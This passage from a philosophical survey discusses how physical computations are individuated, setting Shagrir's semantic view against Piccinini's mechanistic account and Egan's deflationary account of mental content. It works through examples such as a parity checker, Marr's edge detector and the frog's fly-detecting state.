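Some objections to the semantic view target claims its defenders don't have to make, such as that the parts of a computer respond to meaning. Shagrir accepts that they respond only to things like voltages, and that a calculator would run the same way if its digits meant nothing. But what makes a process a certain type can differ from what drives it. Reddened skin is sunburnt only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp can cause identical redness that heals the same way. Sprevak defended the view along the same lines in 2010. The objection assumes that only causally relevant properties can individuate computations, and he pointed out that philosophers have great trouble explaining what causal relevance is.

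Piccinini objects that computer scientists identify computations by their formal properties, and that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't require any interpretation of the symbols. According to Shagrir, Sprevak set this theory aside because it is about mathematical objects, not physical ones. Shagrir grants that theories of physical computers are often purely formal too. For example, a theorist can call P an AND gate without mentioning apples or numbers. But he thinks content helps determine which of P's formal structures the theorist should describe, even if the description leaves content out.

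The content may also be very simple. Sprevak suggests that many computations involve nothing as complex as a sentence, and Shagrir mentions cells in the primary visual cortex, which do not seem to represent propositions. The source of the content can differ between systems. A laptop's states get at least some of their content from the people who use it, while most philosophers would say that a brain's states do not depend on an outside interpreter for their content.

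If what a laptop computes depends on content that its users supply, it is harder to see computation as objective. Piccinini says it is an objective fact that a laptop performs a computation, not a matter of how someone interprets it. Shagrir answers that it is objective which automata the laptop implements, even if its users help decide which of them counts as its computation. In a brain, the contents may also be objective, and then so is the choice of automaton. This is far from Searle's view that any wall can run a word processor, but it does make what a laptop computes depend partly on people.

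### The charge of circularity

Many philosophers want a naturalistic theory of the mind, one that explains mental states without presupposing anything mental or meaningful. Some of them explain content partly in terms of computation. Piccinini objects that these theories are circular if computation in turn depends on content. Sprevak later described a broader version of the worry, without endorsing it. If cognitive scientists hope to explain mental life through the brain's computations, they need to be able to say what those computations are in non-mental terms.

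Shagrir replies that the semantic view rules out only a naturalistic theory of content that relies on computation without going on to explain the content of computational states. Suppose a state is about oranges because oranges caused it while the animal was learning. This explains the state's content without appealing to computation, so the content can help determine which automaton counts as the system's computation without circularity. The circularity remains for anyone who says that a state has its content because of its role in a computation and explains that content no further.

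Such a philosopher could appeal instead to implementation, which Shagrir thinks does not depend on content. He points out that the master argument does not refute the view that having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton. But this view again faces the problem that one device can implement several automata. If a state's role in an automaton gives it content, and the system implements two automata, the theory must either say which automaton determines the content or allow the state two contents.

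Shagrir also doubts that cognitive scientists use computation to get rid of meaning. He says many of them describe computation in terms of representation from the start, and explain how people see or remember without first explaining what makes a brain state about something. That seems a fair description of much of the work, but philosophers who want a naturalistic theory still need an account of content that does not rely on computation. Shagrir thinks none of the competing theories of mental content is fully satisfactory, and he doubts even more that anyone can give a naturalistic account of the content in the machines we design.

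## Piccinini's account of computation without content

If no theory of content is satisfactory, a theory of computation that does not need one is attractive. Piccinini has worked on such a theory since his 2003 doctoral dissertation, and he set it out most fully in *Physical Computation* (2015). Shagrir, a critic, writes in *Review of Physical Computation* that the theory is now perhaps the "received view" of physical computation.

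In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini agrees that the brain's computations manipulate representations. His claim is about how computations are individuated. In a short post, *Computation without Representation*, he says that people may interpret a computation, but their interpretation is not part of what makes it that computation.

### The parts of the definition

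On Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the teleological function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), Piccinini describes a mechanism as a system whose capacities come from its parts, their functions and their organisation. To explain a pocket calculator, an engineer divides it into a processor, a memory, and input and output devices, then divides these into registers and circuits, and finally into logic gates. Computational explanation stops at the gates. The engineer can also explain how transistors make a gate work, but that explanation is no longer computational.

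A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its teleological function. Piccinini took no side in 2007 on what makes something a function, but in his 2015 book he defines functions as causal contributions to the goals of organisms. For a heart, the relevant goal is survival, and for an artefact, it is whatever its makers or users want from it. Planets and storms have no functions in this sense, so they do not compute.

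In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini describes a vehicle as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there and leave it. In a digital machine, the vehicles are strings of digits, and a digit is a state that the machine's parts reliably distinguish from other states. A rule is a map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The machine does not need to contain a statement of the rule. A random-number generator has no such rule, so it does not compute.

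A vehicle is medium-independent if the rule depends only on certain differences between parts of the vehicle. For example, a gate's output depends on the voltages of its inputs and not on the colour or mass of the wires. This requirement is stricter than there being more than one way to do the same job. Corkscrews work in several ways, but they are not medium-independent because they all have to pull corks out of bottles. Morse code needs only long signals, short signals and pauses, which people can make with light, sound or radio. Digestion consists of chemical changes to particular kinds of molecule, so on this account a stomach does not compute.

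Piccinini's earlier definition covered only strings of digits, and it left out analog computers and some neural networks. The 2015 definition also allows vehicles that vary continuously.

### A parity checker and a programmed machine

A circuit holds either a low or a high voltage and starts low. It receives digits one at a time. A high digit switches the voltage, and a low digit leaves it unchanged. After each digit, the circuit outputs its current voltage. The string high, high, low, high therefore produces the outputs high, low, low, high. The last output is high exactly when the string contains an odd number of high digits. Engineers call such a circuit a parity checker and use it to detect errors in data.

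The vehicles here are voltages. The rule gives the next state and the output for each of the four combinations of input and current state. The circuit's function is to produce outputs that follow this rule, which helps people who want their data to arrive intact. Marbles that tip a rocker from side to side could follow the same rule. None of this depends on what the digits stand for. The circuit checks their parity whether they come from a photograph or from random noise.

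We also need a reason to treat 4.8 and 5.1 volts as the same digit. Piccinini thinks the mechanism's components, their functions and their organisation provide one, and that they can determine how to group the voltages of Shagrir's device P without appeal to content.

Instructions look like a harder case because they seem to be about something. Suppose the first two digits of a machine's four-digit instructions select an operation and the last two select a register. When 0110 enters the control unit, 01 connects a circuit that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, and 10 connects that circuit to one of the registers. If the register held 0011, it now holds 1100. A programmer may say that 01 means "invert", but it picks out an operation of the machine itself, and we can explain its effect by tracing which circuits it connects.

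In a passage quoted in *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010), Piccinini stresses that a program is a stable state of a physical component, not merely a description of what a computer does. Its function is to produce the computer's capacities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a universal Turing machine executes instructions that encode the behaviour of whatever machine it simulates.

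The parity checker has no program. Piccinini says that Fodor and Pylyshyn required a computer's steps to be caused by internal representations of rules. Under that requirement, neither the parity checker nor most Turing machines would compute. Piccinini rejects the requirement because computer scientists treat such machines as standard examples of computing systems. He also rejects the philosopher Robert Cummins's view that any system that follows the steps a program describes is executing that program. If the parity checker were executing a program, it would be hard to explain why it is so much less flexible than a laptop.

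Maley (2023) objects in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that some machines process instructions for other machines. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into a processor's basic instructions, and it may run on one computer but produce instructions for another. Maley argues that it would not be a compiler if its strings did not represent instructions. Piccinini could accept this as a point about the word "compiler". The computation would then be the mapping from input strings to output strings, which would be the same even if nobody had built the other computer.

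### The arguments against the semantic view

Piccinini (2004), in *Computation Without Representation*, appeals to how computability theorists and computer designers identify computational states. To tell whether two Turing machines are of the same type, a theorist compares their tables of instructions without asking what the symbols mean.

Maley, like Sprevak, replies that this theory is not about physical things, so we cannot use it to determine which of them compute, just as we cannot use number theory to determine how many clouds are in the sky. This is right about whether a thing computes. But once we know that it does, we still need types for classifying its computations, and the theory supplies types defined without reference to content.

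Piccinini's second argument uses machines that compute without representing anything. A computer can put meaningless strings of letters in alphabetical order, turning "qzf", "bxx" and "mmp" into "bxx", "mmp" and "qzf". Maley thinks that even a sorting program must process representations, perhaps because its voltages stand for letters. But he admits that textbooks are full of automata that turn one meaningless string into another. He and Shagrir accept the consequence that a physical machine built to such a design might not compute at all.

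Maley defends this by pointing out that "computers" were once people who calculated for a living, and that someone who shuffled meaningless marks would not have been computing anything. This is a reasonable point about the older use of the word, but it gives Piccinini little reason to change his mind, since he wants an account that fits current computer science. Piccinini's examples show only that some computations need no content, so a defender of the mixed view can still say that content helps to individuate a computation when its vehicles have content.

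Another argument for the semantic view starts from the function a machine computes. Addition is a function on numbers, and numbers are not inside a calculator, so it seems the calculator can add only by representing them. As Shagrir reports, Piccinini replies that we can specify the function without semantics. We can say that the calculator takes the strings "7" and "5" to the string "12", and so on for every other pair of numerals it accepts. He can say the same about Rescorla's machines in base ten and base thirteen. For Piccinini, the strings are enough to individuate the computation, even if people buy calculators because they care about numbers.

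Joe Dewhurst supports Piccinini's complaint that the semantic view makes a laptop's computation depend on people. He thinks requiring representation makes computation relative to an observer.

Finally, Piccinini argues that to identify a state by its meaning, we must already have a non-semantic way to identify it. Rescorla, in a review of *Physical Computation*, finds this unconvincing. Piccinini refuses to treat content as basic because it is too unlike things such as fermions and bosons, and his argument depends on this refusal. Rescorla replies that biologists do without a reductive analysis of "virus" and economists without one of "interest rate", and he sees no reason why psychologists should need one of "representation".

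Rescorla adds that even if every meaningful brain state has a non-semantic description, it may be a description of neurons rather than the medium-independent kind that Piccinini wants. He complains that Piccinini takes almost all his examples from artificial computers and offers no successful explanation of mental activity at the medium-independent level. This is a gap in Piccinini's argument as applied to brains. But it doesn't support the general semantic view, which Rescorla also finds implausible.

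### When a machine computes wrongly

A theory of computation should allow for mistakes. Piccinini says that a mechanism miscomputes when it is computing a function *f* on an input *i* but produces an output other than *f*(*i*). If our parity checker fails to switch at the last digit of high, high, low, high, its final output is low when it should be high. It has miscomputed, but it need not have misrepresented anything, because its digits need not stand for anything. Conversely, a portrait can misrepresent its sitter without computing anything.

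The definition raises the question of what makes it true that the faulty checker was computing *f*, given that it did not produce the value of *f*. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, thinks that the natural answer, that computing *f* is the checker's teleological function, confuses what a system does with what it ought to do. He imagines three devices of the same kind, which should all produce at most 5 volts in response to a certain input. One does so, another produces 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it produces nothing. If their shared teleological function determined what they compute, all three would be performing the same computation. But the second seems to be computing something else, and the third nothing.

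Tucker therefore separates what a system computes from what it ought to compute. The first depends only on how the system is now disposed to behave, given its internal structure, while the second depends on things outside it, such as its evolutionary history or its designer's plans. A system miscomputes when the two differ. Tucker keeps most of the rest of Piccinini's account, including medium independence and the absence of content. He calls his version individualist because nothing outside a system affects which computation it performs.

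In a reply to Tucker, Piccinini says that the teleological function determines only how to group physical states into digits. The actual transitions between those digits determine which function the device computes. Suppose voltages up to 5 count as 0 and higher ones as 1, and the input 0, 1 should give the output 1, 1, 0. A damaged device receives 3 and 7 volts and produces 3, 3 and 3. Under the proper grouping, its output is 0, 0, 0, so it has miscomputed. Piccinini asks how Tucker can choose among the countless possible groupings without looking outside the device. Tucker answers that the right grouping follows the differences in input that affect the device's outputs.

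Tucker thinks Piccinini's method finds too many miscomputations. If the output is stuck at 3 volts, the method still gives 0, 0, 0, even though the input makes no difference to the output. Piccinini could answer this objection by requiring that the output depend on the input, which would not commit him to individualism. Tucker's version is simpler, but he accepts that more things compute under it, because a system would no longer need a purpose to do so. The disagreement gives neither of them a reason to bring in content.

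### Locks, sprinklers and gears

Maley's main objection is that the definition of medium independence fails however we apply it. Nobody defines the rule a natural system follows, so scientists have to observe which properties affect its behaviour. A cylinder lock computes by this test. Its input is the sequence of heights along the key, its internal state is the position of the pins, and its output is whether the cylinder turns. The key's colour, temperature and material make no difference, and the lock's function is to handle keys in this way. Lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and pistols also pass the test, but Piccinini wants his account to exclude such things.

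Piccinini could instead require that the rule be medium-independent by definition, as the rules of a Turing machine are. Laptops would then count as computers, because engineers build them to follow such rules. But no brain could count as a computer, because no definition specifies the rules that neurons follow.

Piccinini's remarks about corkscrews suggest a reply. We can ask whether a system's function requires a particular medium, and not just whether its mechanism doesn't depend on some of the medium's properties. A sprinkler's function is to put water on grass. Its rule doesn't depend on the water's colour, but nothing could perform that function with voltages. A parity checker could perform its function with voltages or marbles.

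This reply works less well for the lock. Releasing a bolt is a mechanical job, but the lock does it by comparing the heights of the key with the positions of its pins, and an electronic lock similarly compares voltages. Perhaps a cylinder lock contains one very simple computing component. Piccinini is willing to accept what a theory implies about borderline cases if it gets the clear ones right, but Maley would say that a lock is a clear case of something that does not compute.

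The reply also leaves open whether neural processes are medium-independent. In 2013 Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued that trains of neural spikes are medium-independent because spikes are similar whether the stimulus is a sight or a sound, and because a silicon circuit could produce the same pattern. Maley answers that the first point concerns what causes the spikes, not the rule that governs them, and that the second shows only that spikes, like corkscrews, can be made in different ways. A better argument would have to show that the neurons receiving the spikes use only features such as rate and timing, and that only these features matter to the function being performed.

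Maley's differential gears present a different problem. These gears let the wheels on the two sides of a car turn at different speeds, and they did arithmetic in old mechanical computers. Maley thinks the only difference is that the rotation represents the value of a variable in the computer and nothing in the car. Piccinini could reply that the gears also have different functions, since the car needs something to turn its wheels, while the computer could have used voltages instead of rotation. But voltages would have done as well presumably because the computer's users only wanted the answer to a sum.

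### Purposes without meaning

If a gear's function depends on somebody wanting a sum, Piccinini's appeal to teleological function may seem to reintroduce content. Piccinini says that facts about causes make claims about function true, and that these facts are not themselves about purposes. This is easier to accept for a heart than for a calculator, because the goals behind a calculator belong to people, whose intentions certainly have content.

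That does not give content to the calculator's own states. A corkscrew's function depends on what people want to do with wine bottles, but no part of a corkscrew stands for a bottle. Piccinini needs a way to state a computing function without mentioning what the vehicles mean. He can say that the parity checker's job is to produce a high output after an odd number of high inputs, and that the gears' job is to produce a rotation that depends in a certain way on two others. The user's interest in arithmetic explains why the machine exists, but a description of what the gears do need not mention it.

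In his review, Shagrir asks why someone couldn't keep Piccinini's definition but replace the teleological function with a semantic one. Shagrir is right that the account would still be mechanistic. The notion of a mechanism doesn't even distinguish computers from other things, since stomachs are mechanisms too. Piccinini's reason to reject the replacement is that a semantic definition would exclude machines that process meaningless strings.

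Piccinini also lets things outside a system help individuate its computation, which weakens his objection that the semantic view makes computation depend on observers. A laptop's teleological function depends on its makers and users, just as the content of its states does. If their goals are objective facts about them, so are their conventions for reading numerals. Someone who prefers functions to contents for being more objective would have to appeal to living things, whose functions do not depend on anyone's intentions. But a defender of the semantic view can make the same argument about the contents of brain states.

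### Abstract vehicles in concrete mechanisms

Sabrina Haimovici raised a different problem in 2013. A mechanistic explanation has to include the structure of a mechanism's parts, but a computational explanation is supposed to be medium-independent, meaning that it holds whatever the parts are made of. If we describe the vehicles abstractly, as 0s and 1s, we leave out the structure that a full mechanistic explanation requires, but if we describe them as particular voltages, the explanation is no longer medium-independent.

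Piccinini answers that medium-independent properties already include some structure. Calling a vehicle digital, for instance, limits the kinds of physical parts that could process it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo argued in 2018 that this limit is too weak, because any purely functional description also limits which parts could satisfy it. If such limits are enough to make a description mechanistic, calling it "mechanistic" adds very little to calling it functional.

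Coelho Mollo proposed that a system's functional organisation, described without reference to a medium, individuates its computation, while the mechanism explains how a particular physical system implements it. The electronic parity checker and the one made of marbles perform the same computation because they share a functional organisation, and we describe their circuits or rockers to explain how each one does it. This fits Shagrir's observation that voltages implement 0s and 1s without being parts of them. The proposal gives mechanisms a smaller role in individuation than the account's name suggests, but it still gives content no role.

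The philosopher Zoe Drayson, who defends medium independence, has since raised Haimovici's problem with Piccinini again. He replied that what she calls an abstract vehicle is a concrete aspect of the physical vehicle that different implementations share. On this view, the pattern of high and low in the parity checker is as physical as the voltage itself and can have effects.

### The robust mapping account

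In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Piccinini and Neal Anderson, an electrical engineer, return to the problem that Putnam's rock raised about mappings. Their robust mapping account says that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping between the two meets strict conditions. The main condition, which they call physical-computational equivalence, is that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the corresponding computational states do.

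Putnam's rock seems to fail this condition. Someone who knows that the rock is in condition s3 can work out that the automaton has been through A and B and is now back in A, which they couldn't work out from knowing only that the automaton is in A. The physical state therefore carries extra information about the course of the computation, and the mapping should not count.

On this account, whether a system implements a computation depends on its structure and capacities, not its origin, so the account applies to both natural and manufactured systems. Piccinini had already allowed that physical processes without functions might compute in a weaker sense than the one his mechanistic account covers.

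The book also moves medium independence from the vehicle to the computation. Anderson and Piccinini treat a computation as a method for solving every instance of a mathematical problem without insight or guesswork. Such a method can be specified without mentioning a medium, though each implementation depends on a particular one. They use this distinction to answer the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that the brain's signalling depends on its medium because evolution fitted it so closely to the properties of neurons. In their view, this close fit shows only that the brain's implementation depends on neurons.

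The same distinction suggests a new answer to Maley. Medium independence now comes from the definition of the computation. That option seemed to exclude brains, but a mapping now connects the definition to the brain. Maley warned that anyone can stipulate such a mapping. But if physical-computational equivalence is as strict as Anderson and Piccinini intend, scientists would have to find out whether the mapping holds.

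Anderson and Piccinini say that a medium can be used to solve a problem if it can "encode the problem and solution" and carry out the operations that lead from one to the other. A defender of the semantic view might still object that encoding a mathematical problem already represents it. Anderson and Piccinini could reply that encoding is just the mapping, but that mapping is what gives a system's states mathematical content in Egan's sense.

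## Egan's view that content is a gloss on computation

Egan thinks the only content a computational theory needs is mathematical content, the arguments and values of the function the system computes. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a fly, they are giving a gloss, an informal description that helps people see what the theory explains.

Egan developed this position over more than thirty years. In *Must Psychology be Individualistic?* (1991) she asked whether psychologists should classify mental states without regard to the thinker's surroundings. In *Pragmatic aspects of content determination* (1999) she turned to theories that explain meaning in terms of causes or biological functions. By 2014 she had distinguished mathematical content from cognitive content. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the account to everyday talk of belief and to perceptual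 experience.

In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan summarizes the book in three claims. No special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it represents. A state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. People always attribute content for some practical purpose, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything. These claims concern only content, and she thinks the vehicles that carry it are as real as genes.

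### What belongs to the theory

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan uses two mappings to describe an adding device. A realisation function groups the device's physical states into vehicles, much as an engineer groups voltages into digits. An interpretation function then assigns a number to each vehicle. If the states that map to 2 and 3 cause the state that maps to 5, and likewise for other pairs of numbers, the device computes addition.

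A full theory of such a mechanism specifies the function it computes, the algorithm it follows, the structures the algorithm works on, and the neural matter that realises them. It also includes what Egan calls an ecological component, facts about the organism's normal surroundings, especially what usually correlates with those structures. Without these facts we would know what the mechanism computes but not why computing it helps the organism.

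### Marr's edge detector

Egan's main example comes from *Vision* (1982) by the neuroscientist David Marr. Early in visual processing, a filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes how it changes across the image. More precisely, Marr describes the filter as computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian, ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image and G is a bell-shaped curve. G ∗ I is a blurred copy of the image, in which each value is an average of the original values around it, with nearer points counting for more. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how quickly the rate of change is changing.

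We can do a rough version by hand for one row of eight points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, assuming the row continues unchanged beyond both ends. To blur it, we replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which gives 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. Then at each point we add the two neighbours and subtract twice the point's own value. The result is 0, 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, 0. The sign changes between the fourth and fifth points, where the intensity changes most steeply. Marr's model detects these sign changes, called zero-crossings.

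A different algorithm computes the same function in one step. At each point in the original row, we add the values two places to the left and right, subtract twice the value at that point, and divide by four. The output is the same row of numbers, so we couldn't determine which algorithm the filter follows from a theory that specified only the function.

Nothing in this arithmetic refers to an edge in the world. A sharp change in the image may come from the boundary of an object, a change in a surface's orientation or reflectance, or a shadow. In our environment, when sharp changes appear in the same place at several scales of blurring, something physically significant is usually there. The table shows where Egan's account puts each kind of statement, and what would happen to it if an auditory system used the same mechanism.

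| Statement | Where it belongs | In an auditory system |
|---|---|---|
| The filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, so its inputs and outputs represent that function's arguments and values. | Theory (function and mathematical content) | Still true |
| It blurs first and then takes differences. | Theory (algorithm) | Still true |
| One structure holds the input values, and another marks the zero-crossings. | Theory (structures) | Still true |
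| Cells of a certain kind carry out these steps. | Theory (neural realisation) | Still true if the hardware is the same |
| Sharp changes that coincide at several scales usually come from something physically significant in the scene. | Theory (ecological component) | Facts about sound would replace it |
| This structure represents an edge. | Gloss | A gloss about sound would replace it |
| The system mistook a shadow for an edge. | Gloss | It would not apply |

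Egan thinks each of the senses may well have a mechanism of this kind, since it only smooths a curve. The mechanism would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in a brain in a vat. This generality is part of what makes the mathematical description explanatory. In a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the target at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4), which gives the direction and distance to move. A sailor who knows where her ship and a buried treasure lie relative to her home port can find her course by the same subtraction. Because we already understand subtraction, we learn something about the brain by learning that it subtracts.

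For Egan, the causal claim "boundaries usually cause this structure" belongs to the theory, while "this structure represents a boundary", which also implies that the structure can be wrong, belongs to the gloss. She can't separate theory from gloss by asking what would stay the same in an auditory system, because the theory includes an ecological component that changes from one environment to another.

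### What the gloss is for

In 1995 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that talk of what visual states represent is informal presentation and has no place in Marr's theory. Egan agrees that such talk lies outside the theory but thinks Chomsky underrates it. Scientists set out to explain how animals see what is where, and an answer in terms of Laplacians and cells doesn't obviously do that. Saying that a structure represents an edge shows how the mathematics contributes to sight and lets us sort the filter's runs into successes and mistakes.

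A gloss also helps readers keep track of what is happening at each stage of processing, and it can stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet. For example, a vision scientist may call a structure EDGE before anyone knows how the brain produces it.

Egan uses a story to show how much the choice of gloss depends on its audience. Visua is a mechanism that computes depth from the disparity between points in the retinal image, and its states vary with edges in its surroundings. Twin Visua, on a distant planet, is physically identical, but light behaves differently there, so its states vary with shadows instead. Both mechanisms help their owners to see. A textbook writer prepares an edition on Visua for both planets and says in it that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The new edition is accurate but needs cumbersome appendices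 to explain how edgedows relate to what each planet's readers wanted to know, and sales on Earth fall.

The story shows that readers want a description in familiar terms. But someone like Burge, who classifies visual states by their distal contents, could say that Visua represents edges, that Twin Visua represents shadows, and that the new textbook merely reported what the two systems have in common.

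In her 2025 book Egan compares such cases to temperature scales. Just as 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius pick out the same temperature, describing a thought as about H2O and describing it as about XYZ can pick out the same underlying state in Putnam's duplicates. The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers denote the same property, whereas H2O and XYZ are different substances. This seems to misread the comparison, since Egan claims that the descriptions pick out the same state in the head, which can be true even if the liquids differ. The review raises a stronger point when it asks how she classifies that state in the first place.

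### The frog

A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view, usually a fly. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

Egan thinks none of the main naturalistic theories of content can settle the matter. According to causal theories, a state represents what causes it under suitable conditions, but every link in the causal chain from the fly through the pattern on the retina seems to qualify. Defenders of teleological theories appeal to what the state evolved to indicate, but they have at various times proposed all three answers. Other philosophers appeal to a similarity of structure, like that between a map and a city, but a set of brain states is similar in structure to many things.

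According to Egan, the content a scientist assigns to the frog's state depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Someone who studies the frog's place in its habitat will probably say that the state represents a fly. Someone who studies how catching prey keeps the frog alive may say that it represents food, and someone who studies how the visual mechanism works will naturally say "small dark moving thing". Philosophers can add other candidates, such as an undetached part of a fly, since a frog can't catch a fly without catching its parts. Egan replies that scientists write in ordinary language, which favours "fly" over "undetached fly part".

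The choice of content also determines what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a passing airgun pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet if its state means "fly" or "food", but not if its state means "small dark moving thing". The frog's brain is the same in either case. Egan accepts this and says a mechanism misrepresents only relative to a task.

Egan holds that the causal facts limit what a scientist can take a system's states to represent, and that the scientist chooses among the remaining candidates to suit the purpose at hand. To use Egan's example, nobody could justify claiming that a system's states represent stock prices unless the states tracked the market.

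Fodor kept content in the laws of psychology, whereas Egan removes distal content from the theory. Piccinini individuates computations without any content, but Egan thinks that describing a mechanism as computing a mathematical function already treats its inputs and outputs as representing numbers or other mathematical objects.

### Whether indeterminate content is still content

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, is not persuaded by the argument from the frog. Even if we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Which contents are plausible depends on how the mechanism works and the surroundings it works in. Orlandi is right that the inference fails, since a hill exists even though we can't say exactly where it begins.

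Egan agrees that the surroundings and the mechanism constrain content. She and Orlandi disagree about whether a state with several acceptable contents has an imprecise content of its own, or only a set of causal relations from which we choose. The frog example is compatible with both views. To support hers, Egan also needs to show that the causal relations explain everything that content seemed to explain.

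Orlandi also objects to the auditory example. Egan uses it to show that a state of the same kind could have had a different content, but this assumes that the visual and auditory states are of the same kind. Orlandi thinks their kind may depend on what they represent and are designed to represent. An aneroid barometer, for instance, can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. But this example supports Egan at least as much, because an engineer can explain how the barometer's capsule responds to pressure without knowing what the instrument is used for. We can classify the instrument by its use or by its workings. Egan needs to claim only that a computational theory classifies by workings, though Orlandi has shown that this claim needs an argument.

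### Numbers, presidents and the retina

Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content should be called content. Egan compares it to measurement. When we say that an object weighs seven grams, we map its mass to the number seven, but the object has no meaningful relation to the number. If a filter is related to its numbers only in this way, it seems odd to say that the filter represents them.

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, raises a related problem. Egan can let a scientist's interests help determine cognitive content because cognitive content appears only in the gloss. But she puts mathematical content in the theory, so if that content also depends on interests, the theory is no longer naturalistic by her own standard. She could avoid this by saying that a state has mathematical content whenever a suitable mapping exists, but Facchin points out that too many mappings exist.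 Suppose a device adds numbers from 1 to 9. We can map its inputs to the first nine presidents of the United States and its outputs to the second through the eighteenth. When the device takes 7 and 9 to 16, it also takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln.

Egan prefers the numbers because, she says, scientists describe mechanisms with a "toolbox" of functions they already understand, and we know a great deal about addition and nothing useful about adding presidents. She admits that this is a practical reason. But then the mere fact that practical reasons affect the choice can't explain why edges belong to the gloss and numbers to the theory.

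Egan could better defend her view by saying that the theory needs the pattern shared by addition and the function on presidents, and that numbers are a convenient way to state it. Because the two functions have exactly the same pattern, each describes the device's causal organisation completely, and they predict the same behaviour. This defence fits her comparison with measurement and keeps the theory naturalistic, but it concedes much of Orlandi's point and brings her closer to Piccinini. One reason to keep calling the numerical interpretation content is that it can be inaccurate. If an adder malfunctions and gives 6 as the sum of 2 and 3, Egan would say it has misrepresented the sum, and Piccinini would say it has miscomputed. Shagrir has pressed Egan on a harder kind of case, in which one device fits two different logical functions.

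Mohan Matthen thinks Egan gave up too soon on a naturalistic account of mathematical content. In *Representationalism Defended*, he describes a cell in the retina that responds to a small patch of the image. It fires faster when the centre of the patch is bright or the ring around the centre is dark, and slower in the opposite conditions. Suppose the leading edge of a shadow crosses the patch from left to right. While the whole patch is bright, the two effects cancel and the cell fires at its base rate. When the shadow covers only part of the ring, the cell fires faster. Once the shadow covers the centre but not the far side of the ring, the cell fires more slowly, and when the whole patch is dark it returns to its base rate.

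The cell therefore computes a function whose values we can write as 0, 1, −1 and 0. Experimenters can confirm this without asking what the cell means, and chemists can explain how the cell does it. That is a good answer to Egan's doubt about whether a natural relation could hold between a cell and a function. But it doesn't solve Facchin's problem, because the experimenters confirm only that three firing rates go with three conditions, and the names of three presidents would label those rates as well as the numbers do.

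Michael Kirchhoff objects that the mathematical description isn't true of the brain. In his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the Laplacian of a Gaussian is defined for a continuous, noise-free image of infinite extent, and that no group of neurons can compute it with infinite precision. He thinks neuroscientists should treat the Laplacian as physicists treat the ideal gas law, which they use without believing that the molecules of a real gas never attract one another. Egan answers in the comments that every mathematical description of a physical thing is an idealisation, including the claim that a pocket calculator adds. She asks what more it could take for the calculator to compute addition if its causal organisation fits addition over a wide enough range. Her reply is fair, provided she accepts that the brain computes the function approximately.

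### Spheres and lighting tricks

Matthen's main disagreement with Egan is about cognitive content. A photograph that seems to show a sphere may really show a lighting effect on something else. The visual system computes the same pattern, which Matthen calls C, in both cases. When people see something that produces C, they cup their hands to pick it up, and if it is on a slope they expect it to roll. Matthen supposes that these responses are innate, so that children raised in the Arctic, on a prairie and in a rainforest all develop them without much experience of spheres. In that case, he thinks, the content "sphere" has its basis in the visual system and isn't a gloss added from outside.

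Egan would explain a successful grasp by saying that the brain computes C and that things that produce C are usually spheres. Matthen thinks scientists also want to explain why the person uses a cupped hand at all, and that the person does so because they take the thing to be a sphere. He calls the "theory proper" an artificial distinction.

Egan could say that C causes the hand to cup, and that evolution favoured this link because most such things are spheres. This explains each response separately but leaves out what the cupped hand and the expectation of rolling have in common, which is that both suit spheres. Egan can add this fact to the ecological component, since it concerns how behaviour fits the world. But her theory would then include both the usual cause of a state and the fact that the animal's responses to the state all suit that cause. That is nearly everything a naturalistic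 philosopher could want from the claim that the state represents the cause. Egan herself holds that a structure has its cognitive content only because of how the system uses it. Her disagreement with Matthen is then mostly about whether the remaining indeterminacy is serious enough to keep the word "represents" out of the theory.

In her reply to Matthen, *Explaining Representation*, Egan says that a theory of cognition may drop everyday concepts but must then "double back" to show that it has answered the everyday questions. She uses the gloss to do this. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts much of this but warns against concluding that meaning is less real than causation. Scientists have not discovered this if their explanations were allowed to mention only causes from the start.

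### Finding the vehicles

Neuroscientists have to work out which features of neural activity are the brain's vehicles. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe how experimenters look for a neural signal that correlates with something they can vary or record, such as the onset of a cue or a movement. The experimenters provisionally take the signal to represent that thing, propose a computation, and revise both as results come in. They may even change their minds about the vehicle, deciding that the timing of a cell's activity matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important in this work to lie outside the theory. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either realism about content or the view that vehicles also depend on our purposes.

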